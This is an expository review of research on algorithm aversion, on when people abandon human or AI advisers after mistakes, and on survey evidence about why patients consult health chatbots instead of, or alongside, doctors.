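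The clearest evidence of recovery comes from *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023), in which people in Britain managed flood defences by predicting a river's water level and stacking sandbags to match. In each round, participants made a prediction, saw a forecast from either "an algorithm" or "an expert", revised their prediction, and then learned the true level. Every centimetre of error cost them tokens worth real money. Both advisers gave identical forecasts, which were badly wrong in the first round and good in the other nine. Anyone who followed the first forecast lost 30% of their starting tokens.

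The team expected a larger immediate drop for the algorithm but did not find one. People also did not abandon the algorithm for good. Between the second round and the tenth, the weight they gave it rose by 32 percentage points more than the weight they gave the expert, after adjusting for age, gender and initial expectations.

The study had only 87 people, with fewer in each comparison. The extra recovery could plausibly be from about 1 to 62 points, and it was not significant at the 5% level without the adjustment for expectations. The finding of no extra immediate drop for the algorithm is also uncertain, because the data are also consistent with the algorithm losing 25 points more than the expert.

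The timing of the error may explain some of the difference from Prahl and Van Swol's result. The flood forecasters received the bad advice in the first round, before they had come to rely on the adviser, and a forecast that far off may have looked wrong even before they learned the true level. The screen also showed the adviser's average error over 34 earlier periods, so they could see that such a large error was unusual. A patient who catches a chatbot in a mistake rarely has a record like that to consult. She may also stop using the chatbot and never see its later successes, whereas the forecasters kept receiving good advice for nine more rounds whether or not they had used it.

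### Explanations for the difference

One common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect, so a machine's error shocks them and a human's does not. Prahl calls this the "perfect automation schema", a term from research on how people work with machines. The control group hoped the model would get 30 of 50 states exactly right, which seems to fit this explanation, but their hopes for themselves were just as inflated relative to the truth. Leffrang and colleagues also found no sign that people expected more of the algorithm than of the expert beforehand. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked in Study 3a how the model had done compared with expectations, people who had watched it gave average answers close to the midpoint of the scale, which does not fit well with the idea that its errors shocked them.

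In every group Dietvorst and colleagues asked, people thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction, even in groups where few people bet on the model. This contradicts the related idea that people want a chance of perfection and believe only a human offers one.

Another explanation is that people expect a human to learn from a mistake and a machine to repeat it. If so, they would treat the same error as stronger evidence of future errors when a machine makes it. Participants in four of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments compared the model with the human on a scale from 1 (the model is much better) to 5 (the human is much better). On average, they rated the human better at learning from mistakes (3.67 to 3.91) and getting better with practice (3.63 to 3.85), but the model better at avoiding obvious mistakes and weighing information consistently.

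These ratings show that people hold the belief about learning, but not that it caused their choices. Better evidence comes from an experiment cited by Leffrang and colleagues, in which people relied more on an algorithm after watching it improve over time. The belief about learning seems to explain the penalty better than the expectation of perfection does, partly because it also explains why people might forgive themselves. If this explanation is right, people should penalize an AI less when it visibly corrects itself and more when it gives the same wrong answer twice.

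People may also interpret a run of successes or failures differently depending on who or what produced it. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) tested this in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots* with 810 people, using a design that made the mistakes identical across sources. Each person saw 24 track records, each listing eight predictions as successes or failures, and said whether they would count on the ninth to succeed. The researchers attributed the records to an AI model or a human predicting share prices, or to rolls of a die.

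People were 56 percentage points more likely to count on an AI's next prediction when its record was mostly successes than when it was mostly failures. The difference was 61 points for humans and 30 for dice. The gap between AI and humans was not significant in a simple comparison, but a regression showed a somewhat stronger response to the human's record. If anything, a poor record lowered expectations of the human more. The order of the results made little difference for either. People clearly expected a reversal after recent successes only with dice. Streaks therefore do not explain why people would punish an algorithm more than a person.

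The results look different in the last part of the experiment, where people learned how many of their own guesses had been right and then chose an AI or a human as the source of one more record. The researchers had arranged the outcomes so that typical guesses turned out mostly right for some people and mostly wrong for others. Among people who had been judging AI records, 65% chose AI again after doing well and 47% after doing badly. Among those who had been judging human records, 25% chose a human again after doing well and 12% after doing badly. Bad results thus made people less likely to choose the same source again, by 18 percentage points for AI and 13 for humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is only indirect evidence about blame, because the feedback was about the participants' guesses, not the forecaster's accuracy.

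About 82% of the baseline group, which had judged dice, chose AI for the extra record, as did about 82% of the people who had seen the human records. Only 57% of those who had seen the AI records did. Seeing an imperfect AI record seems to have put people off AI, while seeing the same record from a human did not put them off humans any further. Herold and colleagues had identified the dice group's choices in advance as a possible benchmark but stated no hypothesis about them, and curiosity about the other source could explain some of the difference. The pattern resembles Study 3b, where people lowered their estimates of the model and of themselves by similar proportions but changed only their bets on the model. An error's source may affect what people do about it more than how they judge it.

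### Bringing people back after an error

If people stop using an algorithm because they can't do anything about its mistakes, they might keep using it if they had some control. A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. A doctor who can edit an AI's suggested diagnosis has this kind of control, but a patient usually doesn't, though asking a chatbot to reconsider may feel similar.

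How a machine is presented may also matter. Prahl cites a 2016 experiment by de Visser and colleagues in which an automated adviser made more humanlike with a human avatar could recover trust about as well as a human could. Regaining trust this way is worrying, because an avatar is no evidence that the next answer will be right. Good later advice, as in the flood experiment, at least gives people a reason to return.

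### What the experiments predict for the first two premises

People who watched a human make mistakes did not significantly shift towards the model, which is the main result for the first premise. If clients behave the same way, few of them should turn to AI because of a doctor's errors alone. The experiments did not test delay or absence, since the human forecaster was always available. They also used ordinary forecasting errors, and people may react differently to more blatant human mistakes.

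These findings are worse for the second premise. Taken alone, they predict that people who see an AI make mistakes will become more likely to choose a human, even a less accurate one, and that the reaction will be sharpest when a service has just replaced its staff with AI. The five-step argument works only if something outweighs this preference for humans or stops people from acting on it.

If the flood experiment is a good guide, an AI that makes one mistake and then performs well could end up with more influence than a human with the same record. A service used every week would give the AI many chances to perform well after a mistake.

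People also often don't find out that the AI was wrong. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the right answer after every practice forecast, but a patient with a mild rash may recover after bad advice and credit the chatbot. Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they do not see its errors, or when the algorithm itself is out of sight, "as it often is for patients in doctors' offices". Giuliano, the Care Connect patient who did not know AI was involved, could not have blamed it for a mistake.

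Older research suggests that errors easily go unnoticed. Leffrang and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Jaap Dijkstra in which nearly 80% of participants agreed with a flawed computer system for criminal law. Logg and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that people can still prefer a computer's output after seeing it err. But people who agree with a wrong answer may not have noticed the error, in which case they haven't forgiven it and have no reason to go back to a human.

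## When human mistakes do move people towards algorithms

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, watching a human forecaster make ordinary mistakes did not significantly shift people towards the model. People reacted differently in later experiments that made the mistakes larger or more obvious, or changed who normally did the job.

### The size of the mistake

In June 2022 the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy summarised two experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster after learning about earlier errors. Aversion to the AI disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human's error became larger. A later version of the work, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion: When Do People Abandon AI After Seeing It Err?*, also reports that people did not abandon the AI when they learned that both forecasters had the same past error. This is a separate study from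 Prahl and Van Swol's 2017 paper, which has the same main title.

The experiments also found that people abandoned the AI when its error was larger than the error they expected from a human. They did not abandon it simply because it did worse than they had expected it to. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people abandon machines because they are shocked to find them imperfect.

It also suggests that bad human service could make people slower to leave AI, as well as quicker to try it. A patient whose doctors have been wrong three times expects doctors to be wrong often, so a chatbot could make fairly frequent mistakes before she preferred a doctor again. The experiments do not test this directly, because they gave people information about past accuracy and did not follow them through years of disappointing appointments. A stated error is also easier to compare than a series of forecasts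 seen one at a time, which may be why people reacted more calmly than Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did.

### How sound inference can look like bias

The second version of the study concludes that people were "quite rationally updating" their view of which forecaster was more competent. Whether such updating is rational depends on what the person believed beforehand.

Anna expects an AI's forecasts to be off by 10 points on average and a human expert's by 15. She then watches each make ten forecasts, and both turn out to be off by 20. A simple rule for revising her expectations is a weighted average:

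new expected error = (k × old expected error + n × observed error) ÷ (k + n)

Here n is the number of forecasts Anna has watched, and k is the number of forecasts her old belief counts as. A high k means she was already sure. She has dealt with human experts all her life but has hardly used AI, so her k is 30 for humans and 2 for the AI.

- AI: (2 × 10 + 10 × 20) ÷ 12 = 18.3
- Human: (30 × 15 + 10 × 20) ÷ 40 = 16.3

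Anna favoured the AI at first and now favours the human, although both made equally large mistakes. An experimenter would record this as algorithm aversion. If the human had been off by 25, her estimate for the human would have been 17.5, and she would still have chosen the human, despite having just watched the human do worse than the AI.

Ben starts with the same two expectations but is equally sure of both (k = 10 for each). After the same twenty forecasts, he expects the AI to be off by 15 and the human by 17.5, so he should stay with the AI. If he switches to the human as Anna did, his beliefs about accuracy cannot explain it. Either he is biased against the AI or he wants something besides accuracy from a human.

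In a version of Anna's case with the labels swapped, a man has used an AI every day for years and has just met a new doctor. He expects the doctor to be better, sees both make mistakes of the same size, and switches to the AI. On this account, Dietvorst and colleagues found an asymmetry because people at the time knew humans well and algorithms poorly, and it should weaken or reverse as that changes.

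Anna can reason soundly and still choose the worse forecaster if human experts are really off by 25 and she has never had reason to find out. To distinguish her from Ben, an experimenter would have to ask both in advance what errors they expected and how sure they were. Uneven confidence does not fully explain the earlier experiments. In one of the airline studies, people roughly halved their estimates of how often they and the model would be exactly right, whereas Anna would have revised her view of the model much more.

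The rule also implies that a mistake reduces reliance more when someone has just started using an algorithm than after a long run of good results. *When Algorithms Err* reports two experiments in which the effect of a substantial error on reliance depended on whether the error came early or late.

### Mistakes that anyone can see

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman (2026), in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, define a blatant mistake as one that even people with limited expertise confidently recognise. Two of their four experiments compared blatant mistakes with mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot. One used a predictive model in an estimation task, and the other used a large language model in a reasoning task. In both, blatant mistakes put people off the algorithm more. People also avoided another person after seeing them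 make a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm.

Another of the experiments directly replicated an influential study of algorithm aversion, and its results suggest that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study too. Two forecasters can have the same average error even if only one makes blatant mistakes. If a model occasionally ranks a state with a huge airport near the bottom, people may be reacting to how blatant the mistake is rather than to the fact that a machine made it.

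Giving people more expertise weakened the reaction in the first experiment. Perhaps people who understand a task can see that one silly answer is weak evidence about the rest, or trust themselves to catch the next mistake. If so, clients should react more strongly to a blatant mistake than providers do.

The human errors that drive patients away are likely to be the ones they can notice, which are not necessarily the most harmful. Anyone can notice a long wait, a dismissive remark or a letter about someone else's condition, but patients usually cannot recognise a misread scan. The same goes for AI. A chatbot that recommends a hospital that closed years ago will lose users, while one that slightly understates the urgency of chest pain may not. The AI errors least likely to send users back to a human are therefore the ones that only a skilled overseer would catch.

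However, these experiments support only half of the first premise. They measured reliance on decision support, so people who avoided the human adviser who erred may have fallen back on their own judgement instead of turning to an AI.

### Who usually does the job

Humans still do most of the jobs in these experiments, so an algorithm that makes a mistake is normally also the newer option. *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* (Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2025) separated the effect of being an algorithm from the effect of being new in two studies with 1,199 US residents.

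In two studies, Tariq and colleagues randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm was the usual method and, separately, which one made mistakes. In the first, 594 people read about a college where either human officers or an algorithm had reviewed applications for ten years. The usual method was described as essential to the system and the most common one elsewhere (85% used it). Participants then read about a test in which either an officer or an algorithm had to pick out, from 100 old applications, the 30 students who had gone on to fail, and missed 16 of them. In the second study, 605 people read a similar story about a factory, where the human or the algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

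People judged the algorithm more harshly in every comparison, on a six-point scale that combined the seriousness of the mistake with concern about continued use. In the college study, the gap was 0.78 points when humans were the usual method and 0.31 when the algorithm was. In the factory study, it was 0.69 and 0.23. Measured as Cohen's d, the gap fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 in one study and from about 0.8 to 0.3 in the other. A few sentences of background presenting the algorithm as the usual method therefore cut the gap by more than half.

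Participants also had to recommend either humans or algorithms for the future. The table shows the share who recommended algorithms, calculated from the reported support for whichever method had made the mistake.

| Study | Usual method | After a human's mistakes | After the algorithm's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | human | 45% | 11% |
| College | algorithm | 82% | 19% |
| Factory | human | 52% | 6% |
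| Factory | algorithm | 93% | 31% |

When humans usually did the job and a human failed at it, people split about evenly between recommending humans and algorithms. When algorithms usually did the job and a human failed at it, very few people recommended humans. Being the usual method protected algorithms much less than it protected humans. When an algorithm that usually did the job failed, 81% of people in the college study and 69% in the factory study still recommended humans. If this carries over to services, the spread of AI will make people quicker to give up on unreliable humans, but they will still want a human when the AI gets something wrong.

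The framing had a large reported effect on the third measure, whether to retain the erring method, but this mostly reflects a general leaning towards whatever the college or factory already used. Partial eta squared, which compares the variation an effect explains with the variation left unexplained, was 0.16 and 0.24 in the two studies, against 0.01 and 0.02 for the severity ratings. However, everyone had answered a question about keeping the *usual* method. For people who had seen the alternative fail, the researchers reversed the answers, treating a wish to keep the usual method as unwillingness to retain the alternative. A fairer comparison is between a usual human and a usual algorithm that had each just failed. This comparison still shows some penalty for being an algorithm, as support for keeping the human averaged 3.62 and 3.54 out of 6 in the two studies, while support for keeping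 the algorithm averaged 3.03 and 2.77.

It is also unclear whether deference to the usual method is a bias. Ten years of service and adoption by 85% of an industry are evidence that a method works, and in the terms of Anna's example they justify a higher k. Every group saw mistakes, so the table cannot show how far a human's failure moved people from where they started. The participants were also advising an imaginary institution rather than choosing who would treat them.

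### When someone else makes the switch

Some patients choose a chatbot because they have given up on their doctor, but others have the switch imposed on them, as when a clinic uses an AI to replace a nurse they may have been happy with. Prahl and Van Swol (2021), in *Out with the humans, in with the machines?*, studied imposed switches. People made a series of forecasts with advice from a human or a machine, and for some of them the other type of adviser took over halfway through. When a machine replaced a human, people felt more negative emotion, felt they owed the adviser less, and blamed the adviser more for mistakes.

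Prahl's dissertation describes an experiment of the same design in more detail. It followed the procedure of his earlier experiment on hospital supplies, but some of the 675 people in the analysis got forecasts about humanitarian aid instead. The only reason participants heard for the change of adviser was "time constraints". The feedback screen converted each percentage point of error into an estimated 100 deaths in the aid task and into $1,000 in the hospital task.

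In Prahl's chapter "Utilized but Despised", participants reacted most strongly to the replacement in the aid task. Ratings of the adviser's expertise fell by 0.44 points when a machine replaced a human and rose by 0.04 when a human replaced a machine. Ratings of how similarly the adviser and the participant thought fell by 1.16 in the first case and rose by 0.46 in the second. Yet people's use of the advice after the switch did not differ significantly by type of adviser, type of replacement or task.

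That result is a reason not to treat usage figures as a sign of consent. If a clinic replaced its nurses with an AI and patients followed the AI's advice as closely as they had followed the nurses', the clinic could wrongly conclude that patients didn't mind the change. Prahl suggests that people kept using advice they disliked because the task was unfamiliar and they thought either adviser knew more than they did. Most patients are in the same position.

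The experiment does not show that a switch goes better when people choose it, because no group picked its own replacement. People also had no reason to welcome the change, since the human adviser had performed no worse than the machine. A patient who loses a nurse she found careless might react differently.

### Expecting a human to discriminate

Some people have reason to doubt a human provider because they expect worse treatment based on their race or income. Bigman, Yam and colleagues (2021) studied this during the COVID-19 pandemic in *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making*. They note that Black and low-income people are more likely to die from many diseases, and argue that algorithms are less likely than doctors to make biased decisions. People are generally averse to algorithms making moral decisions in medicine, but the threat of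 inequality increased their preference for algorithms. In seven experiments with a total of 961 people, Wu's *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (2025) found that people who attributed inequality to external causes became more favourable to algorithmic decisions in settings including healthcare and recruitment.

People who believe that humans are biased do not necessarily prefer algorithms, however. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Rojahn, Palu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 203 Americans in March 2021. Respondents thought human professionals were more likely than AI to make culturally biased decisions, but still strongly preferred the human professionals. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), an online experiment, over 60% of people wanted an algorithm rather than a human to make decisions about redistribution.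 Concern about biased decisions did not drive this choice, although the researchers had suspected that the algorithm's impartiality would attract people. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) also found that consumers preferred algorithms in a range of scenarios, and that practical matters such as accuracy strongly influenced them.

Bias may affect the choice mainly when people have it in mind, which would reconcile these results. The experiments on inequality prompted participants to think about it, while a general survey lets them think first about competence or kindness. If so, the effect could be brief for most people and lasting for those who often face discrimination. But the experiments changed how people thought about inequality and did not compare people whom a doctor or recruiter had treated unfairly with similar people who had been treated fairly. They therefore provide evidence about the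 effects of expecting discrimination, but very little about the effects of experiencing it.

The algorithm may turn out to be biased too. Another paper, *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, states its finding in its title. Someone who left a prejudiced human for an AI might then feel less anger at the AI's prejudice and less urge to go back. Less outrage doesn't necessarily mean people will choose the AI, but this is one kind of failure for which they seem to judge an algorithm less harshly.

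### Language models as the ones who choose

Language models, as well as people, now weigh human advice against an algorithm's. For example, a hospital might use a language model to combine a doctor's estimate with a risk score, and the model could discount the doctor's estimate.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) tested eight models in mid-2024. Asked to rate trust from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, the models rated human experts higher than algorithms, by between 5 and 31 points on average. The researchers then showed the models ten predictions from each source, with one source 90% accurate and the other 50%, and asked them to bet on one. The models bet disproportionately on the algorithm, often when it was the worse predictor. In January 2026, the researchers repeated the tests with six newer models, including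 GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. These models were much better at picking the stronger predictor, and their remaining tilt towards algorithms was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.06). They also no longer rated human experts higher than algorithms.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, had an agent built on GPT-4 combine two predictions. When both sources made large errors, labelling a prediction as human had a real but tiny effect, cutting its weight by about 1.5 points out of 100 compared with leaving the source unidentified. A machine-learning label made no significant difference. They also conclude that the agent punished human errors more severely, but their regression for that condition does not support this, since the extra penalty per unit of error was slightly larger for the machine (0.075 against 0.063). Neither study is evidence about what patients do. The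 improvement between 2024 and 2026 also suggests that the models' bias against human predictions was partly a failure to read the track records.

### The experiment that is mostly missing

Very few experiments make a human provider fail and then measure whether people hand the task to an AI. Most research on algorithm aversion starts with the algorithm's mistakes and includes the human mainly as the alternative. Tariq and colleagues come close to testing the effect of human failure, but they used an imaginary employer and had no comparison group in which everything went well.

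A direct test would give people a real task with something at stake and randomly assign them a human adviser who performs well, makes an obvious error, makes an error they only learn about later, or fails to turn up. They would then choose whether to let an AI do the next task, do it themselves or wait for another human. If the only choice were between one human and one AI, everyone who left the human would be counted as preferring AI, including those who would rather do the task themselves or wait for someone else. Including an adviser who fails to turn up would test a kind of failure missing from these studies, in which the human forecasters and advisers always gave an answer.

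## Long waits, cost and dismissive treatment as reasons for turning to AI

Patients often can't get an answer from a doctor because the next appointment is months away or the visit costs too much, and some who do see a doctor feel that nobody listened. Most of the evidence on these failures comes from surveys of people's reasons for consulting a chatbot.

### The reasons people give

Pollsters carried out four such surveys between October 2025 and June 2026. The headline percentages are hard to compare because each pollster worded the question differently and counted a different group of people.

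King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) gives the full results of the British survey in which convenience came ahead of long waits. The polling firm Focaldata questioned 2,093 adults online in late March 2026. Fifteen per cent of them had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP (a family doctor) or another part of the NHS, the public health service. A larger group of 866 had used a chatbot for any health purpose, including people who also contacted a GP. Of these, 25% chose long waits from a list as one of their top three reasons. They make up about 10% of all the adults surveyed, but the published figures don't show how many of them used a chatbot instead of contacting a GP.

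West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 5,660 US adults. Gallup asked people who had used AI for health advice in the past 30 days whether each of twelve possible reasons applied to them. West Health doesn't publish the share of adults who were recent users, but it can't be more than the quarter who had ever used AI this way.

KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026. It asked the 32% who had used AI for health information in the past year which of their reasons for doing so were "major". *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Pew asked whether people ever used chatbots for each of eight purposes, and 34% did so for at least one. Pew publishes its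 results as shares of all adults, so the shares of users in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Survey | Reason | Share of AI health users | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | convenient or easy to access | 46% | about 19% |
| King's College London | waiting too long for NHS services | 25% | about 10% |
| West Health | wanted answers quickly | 71% | up to 18% |
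| West Health | felt dismissed or ignored by a provider in the past | 21% | up to 5% |
| West Health | couldn't access a doctor or provider | 16% | up to 4% |
| West Health | unable to pay for a visit | 14% | up to 4% |
| KFF | wanted quick or immediate information or support | 65% | 21% |
| KFF | couldn't afford a provider | 19% | 6% |
| KFF | no regular provider or no appointment | 18% | 6% |
| Kikuchi and colleagues | to get information quickly | 82% | 28% |
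| Kikuchi and colleagues | to get information at little or no cost | 65% | 22% |

About one in five recent American users gave dismissive treatment as a reason for turning to AI, but they make up at most one in twenty American adults. Roughly 4% to 6% of American adults gave each of the clearest access reasons, such as having no provider or no money for one. These shares can't be added together, because people could give several reasons.

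The table lists convenience and access as separate reasons, but they can be hard to tell apart. The British "convenience" answer included the examples that a chatbot is available immediately and needs no appointment. Either a patient whose GP has no appointments for three weeks or one who doesn't feel like phoning could choose it. Wanting answers "quickly" is ambiguous in the same way. The figures for the access reasons therefore probably understate how often poor access plays a part.

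These reasons for turning to AI are more common among younger and lower-income users. According to KFF, 38% of users under 30 gave the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6% of users aged 50 or over. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32% gave cost as a major reason.

### Instead of a doctor, or as well as one

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health also see professionals. In Britain, 25% of adults had used a chatbot in addition to contacting the NHS, 15% had used one instead, and some had done both. Among West Health's recent users, 84% still saw a provider, while 14% skipped a visit because of what the AI told them. West Health estimates that 14 million people skipped a visit, but 14% of the 66 million Americans who have ever used AI for health is about 9 million.

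KFF found that 58% of people who used AI for physical health followed up with a doctor, and 42% of those who used it for mental health followed up with a mental health professional. Not all of the others used AI in place of a visit, since some had questions they would never have taken to a doctor.

Patients may also supplement their care with AI because that care is poor. *Health-Related Generative AI Use Alongside and Beyond Professional Care*, a content analysis of Reddit posts, quotes a patient who used ChatGPT to fill "the gap between rushed consultations and my need for understanding". The patient kept seeing a doctor but no longer relied on them for explanations.

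*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether a chatbot replaces a visit. This field experiment covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers offered free access to a chatbot before the appointment to a random half of the patients who had booked with certain doctors. Only 17% of those offered access used it, and attendance did not materially change.

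The chatbot changed consultations, though. It usually added warnings when it mentioned medicines, and it readily recommended diagnostic tests. Patients with access to it were 4.6 percentage points less likely to leave with a prescription (from a baseline of 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a test (from 23%). They also reported lower satisfaction and less intention to follow the doctor's advice, although several of the survey estimates were imprecise.

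Everyone in this experiment already had an appointment, so it doesn't show what people do when they can't get one. Zocdoc commissioned a survey of 1,186 American adults in February 2026. The company sells appointment booking, so it has an interest in the result. Patients who said they had a doctor they trusted were 40% more likely to book an appointment after using AI. If independent data confirm this, AI may supplement care mainly for people who already have good access and replace it more often for people who don't.

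### When the less accurate adviser is the better choice

Ashish Jha, a former White House COVID-19 coordinator, argues in Axios' *Future of Health Care* that it is absurd to demand that chatbots be as good as physicians when chatbots are so much more convenient. A hypothetical example shows when he would be right.

If a doctor gives the right advice 95% of the time, but a patient can reach her in time in only 70% of cases, she gives timely, correct help in 66.5% of cases (0.70 × 0.95). An AI that is always available and right 80% of the time gives such help in 80% of cases. By this measure, the AI is better whenever the patient can reach the doctor in time in fewer than about 84% of cases (80 ÷ 95).

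The patient can also combine them, seeing the doctor when possible and asking the AI otherwise:

| Strategy | Right advice in time | Wrong advice | No advice in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor only | 66.5% | 3.5% | 30% |
| AI only | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Doctor if reachable, otherwise AI | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0% |

The simple comparison treats wrong advice as no worse than no advice. Let *h* be the harm done by a wrong answer divided by the good done by a right one. The value of each strategy is the share of right answers minus *h* times the share of wrong ones. Relying on the AI alone beats relying on the doctor alone only if 80 − 20*h* is greater than 66.5 − 3.5*h*, or *h* is below about 0.82. Using the AI only as a fallback beats the doctor alone as long as *h* is below 4. For a mild rash, *h* is probably below both limits, but it may be above both for chest pain if the wrong answer is false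 reassurance.

Accuracy also varies from case to case. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a summary of a *Nature Medicine* study, ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies in a stress test. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke but missed others, including some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. If an AI is right in 48% of emergencies, the fallback strategy beats the doctor alone only when *h* is below about 0.92, and *h* is likely to be high in an emergency. Newer models may do better, but an overall accuracy figure would still not show how well they handle the cases that matter most.

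Two more assumptions in the example favour the AI. The first is that late help is worth nothing, although many conditions can wait. If correct advice that arrives late is worth about half as much as timely advice, the doctor alone roughly matches the AI alone, even with *h* at zero. The second is that asking the AI never stops anyone from seeing the doctor. In the British survey, 21% of people who had used AI for health advice had at some point decided against seeking professional help because of something a chatbot said, though some of them were no doubt right not to seek it.

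The example also bears on the second premise. A patient who uses AI as a fallback should return to the doctor whenever an appointment is available, whether or not the AI has made a mistake. Leaving out harm, a patient who relies on the AI alone would do better with the doctor alone only if the AI's accuracy fell from 80% to below 67%.

### How much accuracy people give up for speed

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024), in *False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders*, asked people in 2022 whether a public servant or an AI should decide claims for welfare benefits. The AI was up to six weeks faster in the American study and up to three weeks faster in the British one, but in most scenarios it wrongly rejected more claims than the public servant did. On average, Americans accepted a loss of 2.4 percentage points of accuracy for each week saved, and Britons accepted a loss of 5 points.

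In both countries, benefit claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide, by nearly 6 points on a 100-point scale. Claimants wait for the money, but they would also suffer the wrongful rejections. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept the AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. An official who introduces AI to shorten waits could easily make the same mistake.

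Whether people will accept AI in exchange for faster results depends heavily on what the AI does. In *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, women would accept AI in place of one of the two people who read each scan if results came 10 days sooner. They would accept AI reading scans alone only if results came 39 days sooner. The normal wait was 14 days, so even instant results would not have been enough.

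Waiting mattered far more in *Caregiver Preferences for AI-Supported Telemedicine in Pediatric Palliative Care*, where it accounted for about 60% of caregivers' decisions. The study's model predicted that 97.5% of caregivers would use an AI-supported service that responded within 6 hours, and 55% would use one that took 48 hours. Replacing AI support with doctors and nurses barely changed the prediction. The caregivers were looking after seriously ill children at home, and the AI supported a telemedicine service, so their answers are weak evidence about standalone chatbots. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Medical Consultation in China*, both the public and health professionals disliked standalone chatbots. The public preferred an in-person doctor when waiting time and other features were equal, as the capability and personalisation account would predict.

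All of these choices were hypothetical. They suggest that faster service can make people more willing to accept AI as part of a service, but that it does much less to make them accept AI deciding alone. In the British survey, only 16% of adults said they would be comfortable with AI making unreviewed decisions about their care if this significantly reduced waiting times.

### Bots that stand in front of a person

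In customer service, people often try to get past the AI to a human. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, surveyed 400 people about a recent contact with a chatbot or a live agent. Across two survey rounds, 77% to 79% of chatbot users had waited less than a minute, compared with 24% to 33% of those who dealt with an agent. But chatbots resolved only 34% to 42% of requests, while agents resolved 79% to 87%. Average satisfaction was 2.2 out of 5 for chatbots and 3.1 for agents.

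The researchers then built this trade-off into experiments. Participants chose repeatedly between two routes and had to sit through three of their choices in real time. One route had a queue followed by an agent who always solved the problem. The other started immediately with a chatbot that had a known probability of solving it, and if the chatbot failed, the participant had to queue for an agent.

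If each stage lasts 20 seconds, the agent route takes 40 seconds. The chatbot route takes 20 seconds when the bot succeeds and 60 when it fails, so it averages 40 seconds with a 50% success rate and 30 seconds with a 75% success rate. People chose the chatbot more often as its success rate rose, but even where it saved time on average, the share who chose it was 10 to 70 percentage points lower than it would be if people cared only about saving time.

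Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion, a reluctance to deal with a first stage that may only pass you on to a second. Most of this aversion had nothing to do with AI. People avoided the two-stage route even when the screen didn't mention a chatbot. They also avoided it, though less strongly, when they knew how long it would take. When the human and the chatbot were both imperfect gatekeepers with the same success rate, 49 of 100 people chose the human. The chatbot label significantly reduced uptake only when the researchers doubled the waiting times, although it had more effect in a later experiment where research assistants played the live agents.

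Gatekeeper aversion helps explain why people who like using chatbots at home can be hostile to them on the phone. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash at midnight has chosen to use it and can close it at any time. The Yorkshire patient who hung up on the AI receptionist had to get through it to make a booking. Customers may also suspect the company's motives. Kagan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people disliked service bots because they thought companies used them to save money at customers' expense. Cuts in service staff would strengthen that suspicion.

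However, the experiments guaranteed that a human would be available within a minute or two. In the researchers' model of a service, the chatbot becomes attractive without any encouragement once the queue for a human agent is long enough. This fits the availability example, in which the AI's appeal depends on how hard it is to reach the human. A company could therefore increase use of its chatbot just by letting the queue grow.

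### Embarrassment and distrust of doctors

Some people turn to AI because they want privacy or are embarrassed to talk to a person. Among the recent users West Health surveyed, 18% had been too embarrassed to talk to a person. In the KFF poll, 36% of users, or about 12% of all adults, said a major reason was that they felt more comfortable looking things up privately. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of American adults used chatbots for information they were uncomfortable talking about. In Britain, 25% of users wanted anonymity, but only 10% said they felt uncomfortable discussing the matter with a professional.

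Embarrassment doesn't fit the first premise well. A patient may be ashamed to describe a symptom even to a doctor who is kind, punctual and always right, and shorter waits would not make that patient return. A dismissive doctor can also cause embarrassment, so embarrassment and dismissive treatment overlap as motives, but the surveys don't show by how much.

Distrust of doctors is more relevant to the premise that unreliable human services lead people to rely on AI. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) gave 1,502 American adults health advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. The topics were diet, chest pain and egg freezing. Overall, people found the human nurse's advice more credible than either AI's. But people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent, and the human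 nurse as less competent, than other people did.

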